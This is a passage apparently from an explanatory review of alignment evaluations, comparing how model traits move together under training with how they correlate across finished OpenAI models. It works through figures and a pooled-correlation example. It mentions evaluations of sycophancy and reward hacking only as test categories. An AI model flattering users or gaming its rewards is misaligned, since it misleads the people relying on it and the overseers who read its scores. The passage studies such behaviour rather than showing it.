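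### Moving together and correlating across models

Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured whether traits correlate across models, which is a separate question from whether they move together under training. They compared 13 finished OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, compared with 0.540 among Petrova and Burden's behaviours. The correlation was still higher than chance would produce, and the first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent in shuffled data. Adjusting for capability lowered the average correlation to 0.063.

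The correlations were strong within some groups of evaluations, such as two tests of sycophancy, but two tests of reward hacking were not closely related. At the same company, one training change improved scores on 44 of 53 evaluations, but scores on such evaluations were only weakly related across finished models.

The two findings are compatible because raising every model's scores equally leaves the correlations unchanged. If only half of OpenAI's models received the trait training, and it raised each of two unrelated traits by one standard deviation, the earlier formula for pooled groups gives a correlation between them of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

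When researchers train one trait and others change with it, this is evidence that the training caused those changes in that model and with that training method. Developers can use the result to predict side effects. If only the trained trait was rewarded, the result also shows that the network or the answers it gave before training link the traits. It does not show that preference training created the link, or that assistants from different developers differ along one dimension.

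A correlation across models helps predict one trait from another. If honesty and fairness correlate at 0.54, honesty scores account for 29 per cent of the variance in fairness, which is useful when nobody has tested a model's fairness. But the correlation does not show how training a model for honesty will change its fairness. Warmth and accuracy could correlate positively across assistants because some developers do better work on both, even if training any one of those assistants to be warmer made it less accurate. Warmth training reduced accuracy in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.
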